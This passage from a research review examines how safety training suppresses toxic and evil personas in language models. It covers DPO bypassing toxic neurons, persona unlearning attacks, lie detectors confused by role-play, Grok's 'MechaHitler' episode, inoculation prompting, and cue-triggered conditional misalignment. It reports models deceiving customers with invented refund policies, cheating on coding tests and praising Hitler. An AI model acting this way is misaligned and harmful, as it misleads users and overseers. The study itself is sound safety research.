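where x is the incoming activation and σ is now the neuron's activation function. Each neuron i has a key kᵢ, which determines what makes it respond, and a value vᵢ, which it adds to the output when it does. The researchers found neurons whose values made swear words and insults more likely.

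They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic neurons were almost unchanged. Training made tiny adjustments throughout the network that together moved x away from the regions where those neurons respond. For the opening "You are such a piece of", the original model's most likely next word was a swear word. After training, that word ranked third, behind "work" and "art".

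To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten, so that they responded more strongly. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, with no loss of fluency. The parts that produced the toxicity were still there, and training had only bypassed them. But a user typing prompts can't edit neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how easily toxicity would return in ordinary use.

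Later work confirmed that the change is shallow but found that these neurons explain little of it. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They then set only the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activity after training. This reduced toxicity much less than DPO did.

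| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop from the 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

The rest of the drop came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, so each layer's total contribution fell slightly. When Yang and colleagues imitated this pattern by changing the activity of about 55% of neurons by 1%, they matched or beat DPO at reducing toxicity in all four models. They conclude that the harmful abilities are only thinly masked, and that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might expose them.

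In both experiments, researchers trained base models for this one purpose rather than using commercial assistants that had gone through full post-training. They also measured toxicity largely through offensive language. A neuron that makes swear words more likely isn't a character, and a manipulative persona might never need it. The experiments are good evidence about how preference training works, but weaker evidence about what it does to a whole persona.

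### Villains in the training text

If the traits come from pretraining, researchers should be able to find the kind of text the models learned them from. Vetter and colleagues tried this for 23 of the features that cause emergent misalignment when researchers strengthen them. They ran a million web documents, drawn equally from 24 subject areas, through the models and ranked the documents by each feature's average activation.

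Many of the top documents described fictional villains, often on fan sites. Others were about domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who presented violence as self-defence. Sarcasm features responded to irony and mockery on many subjects, especially in blogs and opinion pieces about politics or morality.

This evidence is correlational. The developers of the four models haven't disclosed their pretraining data, so the researchers used an open collection that probably resembles it. Also, a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it. To show that such documents did, someone would have to add them to a model's pretraining data or remove them, which the researchers could not afford to do.

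Even so, the documents suggest that the model may have learned what villains are like mostly from writers who were not villains, much as the disabled personas talked like outsiders' ideas of disability. Much of the material is fiction, which is a poor record of how people behave. A villain in a story often announces his plans and enjoys his cruelty, while a real fraudster tries to sound like an honest businessman. Many of the authors also condemn what they describe. The feature responds even to accounts by survivors of abuse, who record the abuser's behaviour without sharing his character.

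The way researchers bring out a trait adds to the theatrical quality. One description that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used for their evil vector gives Alex "a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm" and has him take satisfaction in other people's pain. They sorted the answers using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to wounded pride, harm for an ideal, and sadism. Sadism became more common over pretraining in both OLMo-3 and Apertus. The models' idea of evil may have become more sadistic, or the models may just have got better at following a description that mentioned enjoying pain.

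Steering OLMo-3 with the vector from dialogues very rarely produced sadism and instead produced more harm for the sake of an ideal. The "evil" in a model is thus a collection of portrayals, and the form of the text affects which one appears. This could explain why models play subtle schemers so badly. It also means that a search for a storybook villain could miss duller vices, such as quietly favouring an employer over a customer.

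### Is a trait that researchers can bring out a tendency?

One objection to much of this evidence is that steering shows only that a model can represent a trait. Cruelty that researchers induce by steering, like a persuasive bigot written on request, is evidence that the model can produce such text, not that it tends to.

The base model's behaviour supports the objection. Before safety training, and without steering, OLMo-3's continuations about Alex had an average evil score of 1.5 out of 100. The model had a working representation of evil, but it rarely showed in its continuations of neutral prompts. In the study by Vetter and colleagues, models trained on good advice gave at most one misaligned answer in 240 (0.42%), although they contained features that could make them malicious.

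Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never made the models misaligned, which shows that the features Vetter and colleagues selected do represent something harmful. This result doesn't show how often those features become active when no one strengthens them.

Their experiment with web documents more directly separates a model's ability to represent a bad character from its inclination to act like one. Training on the documents that most activated a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but didn't reliably make the models misaligned. Training on answers that another model wrote from the same documents did, with a misalignment rate of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B. Answers based on random documents raised the rate to only 4.0%, so the villainous subject matter contributed to the effect.

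Vetter and colleagues suggest that such training attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. On this reading, a model acts like a villain only if it has a representation of the villain and something leads it to treat the villain as itself. Safety training could then work well by weakening the connection between the villain and the assistant's role, even if it left the representation unchanged.

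Evidence that a model is inclined to behave badly would have to come from activity that researchers didn't force. In OpenAI's misaligned versions of GPT-4o, for example, the toxic persona feature was active on ordinary test questions, and the answers were bad. Steering is still useful for testing whether training removed a bad character, because removal depends on what the model is still capable of. If adding a vector makes a finished assistant evil, post-training has not removed its ability to be evil.

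### What removal would look like

*LLM Persona Unlearning* gives removal a precise definition. Let E(c, x) be how strongly a model expresses a persona, from 0 to 1, when it answers question x under an instruction c that requests the persona. The persona is inaccessible at tolerance ε if

E(c, x) ≤ ε for every such c and x.

If safety training has removed the flatterer character, the model may still be able to describe a flatterer, but it should no longer act as one when told to. This standard is demanding because it applies to every possible prompt, and a test can try only some of them.

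The researchers first measured how easily instructions could bring out five bad personas in ordinary finished models. They used a forgetting score from 0, where the persona dominates the answers, to 100, where it doesn't appear. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0 when instructed to be impolite, 0.5 when instructed to be sycophantic, and 83.4 when instructed to be evil. Existing safety training had apparently made the evil persona hard to bring out in this model but left the impolite and sycophantic ones easy to bring out. Gemma-4-12B scored only 26.9 for evil, so the protection varies between models.

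Standard methods for making a model forget facts worked poorly on personas. One made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to repeat its old rude answers, but the model wrote new rude ones instead. Another damaged the model's writing so badly that the judge could assess only 19 of 250 answers, which made the method look successful, with a forgetting score of 73.7.

The researchers' own method, PACE, uses a persona vector. It trains the model on prompts that request the bad persona, changing the activations just before the answer so that they point less along that vector and otherwise resemble those for a good persona answering the same question. The table shows forgetting scores for Llama-3.1-8B. For the last column, another model tried five times on each of 50 questions to bring the persona back, and the researchers counted the worst answer to each question.

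| Persona | Original model | After PACE | After PACE, worst of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100.0 | 75.5 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Evil | 64.1 | 100.0 | 91.5 |

Impoliteness did not return under repeated attempts or in four other languages. Sycophancy and hallucination partly returned, so PACE had suppressed them without removing them. PACE also lowered Llama's score by about 2.5 to 5 points on a combined measure of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. It was less reliable in some larger models, where the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. In one published example, Gemma-4-31B still praised a user's plan to take out a variable-rate mortgage on a friend's advice.

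Even the perfect scores don't prove removal. PACE changes the model's activations before it answers, so the model may only be bypassing the persona, much as GPT-2 bypassed its toxic neurons after DPO. To help tell the difference, researchers could add the old persona vector, and vectors computed from other kinds of text, to see whether the edited model still responds to them. They could also train the edited model on a few examples of the persona. It should need about as many examples as a model that never learned the persona if the persona is gone, and far fewer if it was only suppressed. *LLM Persona Unlearning* reports neither test, leaves further training to future work, and uses a single training run for each result.

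Suppression can still last. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness, and on average 84% of the safety gains survived the second stage. But helpfulness training isn't meant to restore bad behaviour. Lee and colleagues cite attacks that were, some of which undid a model's safety training with as few as 100 examples.

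Removing a bad character completely might not be desirable. A model that could no longer represent a manipulator would struggle to warn a user about one or write a convincing thriller. The definition in *LLM Persona Unlearning* avoids this problem by letting the model keep its knowledge of the persona, but that knowledge could also make the persona easier to relearn.

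## Is the vice the model's own, or is it only acting?

A model that can still play a manipulator after safety training isn't necessarily manipulative. An actor who plays a murderer has no hidden wish to kill, and a model that speaks cruelly because the prompt told it to is following an instruction. The same model will play a saint, and nobody takes that as evidence that it is secretly good. On this view, persona experiments measure obedience and acting skill, and the vice belongs to the character or to whoever asked for it.

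If a model is only acting, it should show far more vice when a prompt asks for it outright than when the prompt only hints. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.3, on scenario questions about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Some prompts described a job application or a court evaluation where a certain kind of answer would help. Most models shifted their answers in the expected direction, but an explicit instruction to look bad had a much stronger effect. Psychopathy scores changed the least.

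Models also drop many roles as soon as a user lets them. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examined prompts from MASK, the benchmark on which all the leading models had lied fairly often. In one prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing stage directions, and assured the President that everything was secure. MASK would count this as a lie. Smith and colleagues compare it to a novelist writing false sentences and expecting readers to know that they are fiction. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always gave its real identity.

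They also asked four Google models whether such prompts seemed to come from real use. All except Gemma found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Some of the lying that MASK records may therefore be fiction writing. But the question itself invites doubt, so these answers don't show that the models regarded the scenes as fiction while responding to them.

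Some personas are harder for a model to drop. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers could rarely get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was mistaken when it said it was Qwen, rather than lying or acting.

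### Who is doing the acting?

A human actor has a personality to return to after the show, but Shanahan and colleagues argue that a base model has no true voice behind its characters, and that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, there is neither a hidden villain behind the characters nor a decent performer pretending to be one. The researchers are less sure about post-trained models, where the distinction between a model and its characters may start to break down. Nearly all commercial assistants are post-trained.

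In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) raises a problem for comparing a language model to an actor. A character on stage sounds furious because the actor intends to portray fury. If a language model has no intentions, it lacks what explains the actor's performance. Shevlin considers another comparison, the Surrealist game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result usually makes sense even though nobody planned it. This describes early base models quite well, but modern assistants keep a stable personality, take in new information and cooperate with other agents. Shevlin suggests that it may be right to credit them with limited, graded versions of beliefs and desires.

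None of this proves that a model's vices are its own. But saying that a model is "only acting" assumes that it has a self apart from the role, with better values, and whether such a self exists is part of the dispute.

The objection also matters little to the people who are harmed. Shanahan and colleagues point out that an agent with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while in character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about false information, which can mislead a reader whatever the model's reason for producing it. Acting is also innocent only if the audience knows about it, and a customer who talks to a company's chatbot usually hasn't seen the system prompt.

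Nor does following instructions explain harm that the prompt didn't request, as when ChatGPT could not do arithmetic as a physically disabled person.

Whether a vice is the model's own still matters for predicting behaviour, because a vice of its own should carry over into other roles, while one that belongs to a role should disappear with that role. A vice of its own might also change what the model represents as true, whereas a model that is only playing a role should still represent the truth while its character denies it.

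### Does the model believe what its character says?

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests this with ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, the researchers had another model write 120 false statements the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics they would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". Since all the statements are false, a difference in how a model represents the two sets can't be due to one set being true.

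The researchers brought out these personas in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in four ways. The simplest was a system prompt that described the person's era, style and knowledge. Another was a prompt containing up to 32 biographical questions and answers, without the person's name. They also fine-tuned the models on 300 answers written in character. The most thorough method was longer character training, which combined a written account of the person's outlook, preference training and self-descriptions in the person's voice. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on bad medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment.

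To find out what the models represented as true, they used a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as its input. They recorded the activations h at the end of 800 true and 800 false statements, then chose weights w and a constant b so that

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

was high for the true statements and low for the false ones. As before, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The probe can then score new statements. Because further training can shift all of a model's scores, the researchers rescaled them:

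rescaled score = (s − F) / (T − F),

where s is a statement's raw score, and F and T are the average raw scores of known false and true statements. A typical falsehood gets 0 and a typical truth gets 1. If F is −2 and T is 2, a raw score of −1 becomes 0.25.

The study also tested behaviour in two ways. In the first test, the researchers wrote a false claim into the model's side of a conversation, replied that many experts disagree, and recorded whether the model defended the claim. In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from that claim. The table shows the results for Llama.

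| Training | Rise in probe score | False claims defended | False claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models behaved as one would expect an actor to, both when prompted and when fine-tuned. With the system prompt, Llama convincingly took on the person's identity in every test, but its representation of what was true barely changed. Fine-tuning on 300 answers gave similar results. When challenged, the fine-tuned models usually withdrew the period's false beliefs, often while staying in character. They weren't just giving in to any disagreement, since when Llama was challenged on true statements that the person would have accepted, it defended them 65% of the time.

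Emergent misalignment had a deeper effect. The model's internal representation of statements that denied historical atrocities, or praised people who had committed them, moved more than a quarter of the way from false to true. The misaligned Llama also defended false claims more often than true ones (56% compared with 35%), while ordinary models did the reverse. Only 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were visibly misaligned, so a model can change considerably inside while rarely behaving badly. The researchers suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

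But the two probe results are not fully comparable, because the rise of 0.05 is for outdated beliefs and the rise of 0.28 is for claims about atrocities. The outdated beliefs ended up at 0.43 after fine-tuning, so they must have started at about 0.38, presumably because old scientific mistakes often sound plausible. The 56% comes from 390 claims on 13 subjects, including harmless ones. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, since emergent misalignment still had the larger effect when the researchers trained characters with the same method and number of examples.

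The results of the longer character training are the hardest for the acting view to explain. The training raised the probe score by less than half as much as bad medical advice did, but Llama defended the resulting false claims slightly more often. Llama also became 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern facts. Apparently, a role can become more like an outlook if developers train it thoroughly enough. The default assistant is also a character developers have trained at length, so the difference between a model's role and its own views may be one of degree.

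A probe finds whatever separates the true statements from the false ones in its training data, so it doesn't measure belief directly. It could be detecting how likely a sentence is to appear in text, or how well the sentence fits its context. A claim about the aether might score higher after a prompt about Darwin just because it suits the prompt. The persona prompts did lower scores less for the person's false beliefs than for other false statements. But the direction that separated what the person would accept from what they would reject was almost unrelated to the direction for truth, so the probe was not simply detecting the persona's opinions. Its scores also predicted behaviour to some extent. The fine-tuned models defended about 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above average, and about 7% of those that scored one below.

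### Lie detectors under role-play

If a probe can track what is true while a model plays a persona, developers could use it to detect lies. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing detectors on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models, using 15 personas that deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently says, even if it matched the persona's beliefs.

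The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the detector tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones. Most detectors did well at first, but every true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and every false answer a persona prompt, so a detector could succeed by recognising the prompt. They therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt.

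The table shows five existing detectors and a new one, all tested on Llama. In the last column, the true answer broke an instruction and the false one followed it. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets, and the detector compared "(13)" with "[11]".

| What the detector learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
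|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Asking the model whether it has just lied | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

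Many of the detectors had apparently learned to recognise disobedience rather than lying. Developers train models to be honest, so a model that lies is usually also disobeying. But when a model is told to play a flat-earther, it disobeys by answering truthfully. The new detector, in the last row, avoided this mistake because its training data included questions that the model was ordered to answer wrongly. It scored at least 0.90 for all three models.

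The new detector's success is good evidence for the acting view. Even when a model is prompted to be a flat-earther, its activations distinguish true answers from false ones in the same way as when it is the default assistant. The small arithmetic network in Joshi's experiment also computed the true answer while it imitated an unreliable author. But a model can retain the truth without being aware that it is pretending. Detectors can probably also be misled in ways that nobody has found yet. On Gemma 4, one of the older detectors passed this test and two others designed to mislead it, but scored only 0.17 when all the answers followed the persona prompt.

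These results raise a doubt about the study of historical personas, which used a probe trained on plain statements. A similar probe, in the first row of the table, did little better than chance. The comparison may be unfair, because the study of historical personas found that such a probe fails in chats if it uses Llama's middle layers but works well in a deeper layer (0.92), and the study used that deeper layer for its main results. Von Klinski and colleagues also criticize the study for presenting the false statements as the user's words instead of having the model produce them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that presenting them as the model's words made no significant difference.

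In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used role-play to build a lie detector. They had four models play deceptive and honest characters, then took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. In three of the models, the resulting direction detected unfamiliar kinds of lie better than detectors trained on a single kind did.

The main role-play directions had trouble distinguishing lies from honest answers when a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Llama gave the exact reply "I do not know the answer" 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly, and these directions separated the two groups no better than random directions did. They mostly reflected the wording of a denial, which was the same whether or not the model was lying. A direction based on the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody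 could answer did better in two of the models and slightly better in a third.

Ranking answers correctly is also easier than catching lies without flagging honest answers. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, all six detectors they compared missed more than half of the lies in every model.

A tester can also look for deception in a model's behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues imagine an agent that has to sell a car for more than it is worth. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. A dishonest agent would have to lie to the first buyer about the age and to the second about the mileage, so a tester who plays both buyers can expose it.

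Smith and colleagues use a similar standard to distinguish strategic deception from reflexes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent might believe, while an opossum plays dead by instinct. By this standard, some of the lies in KnownLieBench look more like reflexes, since the customer service agents lied to suspicious customers about as often as to trusting ones. The agents may still have adapted what they said to each customer.

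### Why are models such poor villains?

If every human vice were waiting inside a model, one would expect the model to portray vices well when asked. Yet the models that Yi and colleagues tested played villains worse than moral paragons (2.62 against 3.21 on average), even though each prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and described the character and the scene. The judge model rated each lapse from 1 to 5 for severity, and the score was

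S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15N,

where D is the total severity, M is the severity of the worst lapse and N is the number of times the character speaks. The difference of 0.59 between paragons and villains therefore amounts to about one extra point of severity, which is consistent but not dramatic.

One scene shows what tends to go wrong when models play villains. Maeve, a cunning queen, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, an equally calculating king. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on, had her call him an "arrogant fool", and he flew into a rage and threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6 wrote an exchange of calculated smiles and veiled provocations. GLM-4.6 scored highest of the models for playing villains (2.96), although it ranked only tenth on a leaderboard for general conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top of that leaderboard but scored 2.53 for villains with reasoning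 and 2.48 without.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which they suspect penalises deceptive language more than ordinary aggression. This is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after safety training, and their figures for individual traits support it only in part. Hypocritical villains had an average penalty of 3.55 and deceitful ones 3.54, both above the average of 3.41 for negative traits, but manipulative villains had only 3.39. Loyal villains had a penalty of 3.74, and even loyal paragons had 3.43, so the models' difficulties do not closely follow how immoral a trait is.

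The study weakens the claim that a model contains every human vice in its full, subtle form. The models may have learned only the crude villains of fiction, or they may have learned subtler ones that post-training made hard to bring out, and we can't tell which from the scores.

A model that is bad at acting can still be harmful. To play a schemer, it has to keep the character consistent over a whole scene, but cheating a customer may take only one false sentence. In KnownLieBench, some models invented company policies to avoid paying refunds, although nobody had told them to lie.

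### Do dark traits come as a set?

A model could also have some vices without others. When Lulla and colleagues trained models on one dark trait at a time, the models seemed to take on the character of a general type of unpleasant person. But in *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) found that the traits were easier to separate when they changed a model's activations directly.

Researchers had Llama 3.3 70B comment on 140 questionnaire statements, first as a Machiavellian person and then as a kind one. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity differed most between the two sets of comments. The top three were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". The researchers then strengthened all three while Llama, with no persona, rated its responses to 12 situations on a scale from 1 to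 5, with higher scores meaning darker choices.

| Situation | Normal score | Score with features strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a colleague's error to get ahead | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Claiming credit for the team's work | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Letting a useful misunderstanding continue | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Retaliating after a public insult | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Letting a colleague take the blame | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hiding a car's defect from a buyer | 1.0 | 1.0 |

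On an empathy questionnaire, Llama's score for callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, but its score for understanding other people's emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. People with dark traits show a similar combination, which helps them exploit others. Berg and Lulla classed the last two situations in the table as deception, and the scores for both stayed the same. They suggest that safety training may have protected honesty better than it protected concern for other people.

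The evidence for this separation is thin, coming from one model, five runs per condition and two questions about deception. In a separate game where Llama could lie to another player, the features again made no difference. But prompting Llama to be "a deeply Machiavellian person" didn't change its answers in the game either, so the game was probably a poor test. Some of the other results also involve dishonesty. Letting a misunderstanding continue is close to deception, and with the features strengthened Llama became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner.

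The Machiavellian prompt shows that the model could also endorse deception. With this prompt and no change to its activations, it averaged 4.83 over the 12 situations, or 58 of a possible 60 points. Even if it lost both missing points on the same question about deception, its score on that question must have risen from 1 to at least 3. The three features apparently do not control deception, but a simple instruction can bring it out. Training can too, since the models that Lulla and colleagues trained on dark traits told more lies for money.

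When Berg and Lulla strengthened the features one at a time, each had a somewhat different effect. "Acting without consequences" had the broadest effect, and made the model more willing to retaliate and to ignore bullying. "Manipulation and control" mainly affected exploitation. "Disregard for societal expectations" strengthened the model's support for harm in moral dilemmas where it already endorsed harm, but did not make it endorse harm in any new ones. On average across the 12 situations, the separate increases add up to 0.85 and the combined increase was 0.77, so these averages don't support Berg and Lulla's claim that the combined effect was greater than the sum of the separate ones.

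They also tried three features found by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". These raised Llama's score on a questionnaire about its own dark traits from 2.56 to 2.96, but its average over the 12 situations did not rise (1.38 before and 1.33 after). A model can therefore describe itself as a worse character without making worse choices. The choices were only ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would treat a real colleague.

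## What can developers do, and what does each remedy cost?

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into some of the worst posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that it made other Nazi references unprompted. xAI stopped Grok's public replies that evening and apologised a few days later.

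xAI blamed an update from late on July 7, which added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt and stayed live for 16 hours. By changing the instructions and testing again, xAI traced the problem to three lines. One described Grok as blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to engage users, and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

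None of the three lines is an instruction to praise Hitler, so the case looks more like susceptibility than obedience. In May 2025, by contrast, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports xAI's explanation that someone had changed the prompt without permission to dictate an answer on a political topic. The July instructions described only a manner, and Grok supplied much of the character itself. Users supplied part of it too, because the instructions also told Grok to match the posts around it, some of which were extremist.

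The three lines may not have been the whole cause. The explanation comes from xAI, which had also changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier. Czopek reports that the new instructions were to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Willison found that the line about offending people was not in the prompt history xAI had published. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, an expert argues that a change in training would explain the posts better than a system prompt would.

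To test the effect of the instructions alone, reporters later gave Grok the system prompts xAI had used at different times and asked it 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. With the July 11 prompt, its answers were further to the right on more than half of the questions. A business version without such instructions was much more neutral. A few sentences can therefore shift a deployed model's opinions, but a shift to the right on economic policy is much less extreme than praising Hitler.

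Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used two of the blamed lines as a system prompt for another model, GPT-4.1, and found no misaligned answers to their standard questions. The same lines brought out many such answers in versions of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on insecure code. This suggests that the effect depends on what a model has learned, which gives some support to the expert's argument. But the questions didn't come from a thread full of extremist posts, so the result doesn't rule out xAI's account of what happened to Grok.

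### What a role may change

Anthropic's constitution lets a business give Claude a persona, but it compares the model to an actor whose own values should stay the same from role to role. A business may not use a persona to make Claude abandon its principles, and Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. False lines in a story that a user has set up don't count as lies, because the honesty rules cover only sincere statements.

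These rules are an aim, and a deployed model can fall short of a similar one, as Grok did. In its statement, xAI also assumed that Grok has core values apart from its manner, and said that an instruction about manner led Grok to ignore them. In the simulated-characters view, the default assistant is itself one character among many, so its values may not carry over to other characters unless developers train for that.

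The quickest remedy is to edit the prompt. xAI removed the outdated code and began publishing the new system prompt. Editing the prompt takes almost no work, but it leaves the model as susceptible as before, and a company can reverse the change just as quickly. The Decoder reports that on July 15, a week after the posts, xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

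Remedies that change the model can narrow the range of characters it plays well. Safety training may already make models worse at playing villains, and activation capping could limit fiction in a similar way. Shen and colleagues' retraining made most models less faithful to their personas' values, so a model playing a religious traditionalist could leave out part of a legitimate argument along with the abuse.

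### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers can't always keep bad examples out of their training data. A set of programming solutions may include some that cheat, for example by returning the one answer that a test checks for. As emergent misalignment shows, a model can learn from such examples that it is a bad character in general. With inoculation prompting, developers try to prevent this by adding explicit instructions to the training examples to produce the bad behaviour. They leave these instructions out when people use the model.

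According to Marks and colleagues, the method works by changing what the examples imply about the assistant, as with the insecure code written for a class. Suppose a malicious character is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to write a certain piece of insecure code unasked. Training on that code then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by about ten. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters will write it, so training on it hardly changes the odds.

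Two teams developed the method independently and published papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Although every training example contained both habits, the trained model replied in English when the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

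The same team then used a single line, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", with three training datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The line almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases. One dataset contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction had to describe the trait, as a similar one that only mentioned writing code had no such effect.

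Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising. Training reduces the loss −log P(answer), so it changes a model most when the answer is unlikely. If an instruction raises an answer's probability from 1% to 90%, for instance, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.1 before any training, so the training does less to change the model's default character. The method stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects, but the inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

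In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the narrow fault itself. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model only on programming solutions that cheated, paired with an instruction to cheat. With two of the four instructions, the model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training. In another, they trained a model on Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Asking for a mean reply during training made the model's later replies less abusive and, if anything, slightly more persuasive.

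The wording of an inoculation prompt matters a great deal. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". The developer also has to know which fault to name. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to comply when someone asked for the bad behaviour. That is a serious drawback for persona prompts, since many ask for bad behaviour more or less openly.

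### Faults that return with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found a more general problem they call conditional misalignment. A model can look well behaved on standard questions but give malicious answers when something in the prompt resembles its training data. They tested inoculation, as well as the simpler remedies of mixing bad examples with good ones and retraining on good examples afterwards. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. The third row gives results for the educational version of the insecure code, which works much like inoculation.

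| Training | Model | Standard questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat answers | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Retraining on good examples worked best. The rate with the cue was low, at 0.41%, but still about ten times the rate without it. In the original study of emergent misalignment, the educational version was the control that seemed to remove most of the effect. It still did in GPT-4o, where the cue raised the rate only to 0.3%. The remedy's success therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

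In one test of inoculation, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on biographical facts that fit Hitler, mixed with ordinary examples. When a question used the answer format from those facts, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Of ten models trained with an inoculating instruction, seven claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of their answers. But when the researchers put the instruction back, the models nearly always made the claim. Some also did so under similar instructions, and even under some with the opposite meaning.

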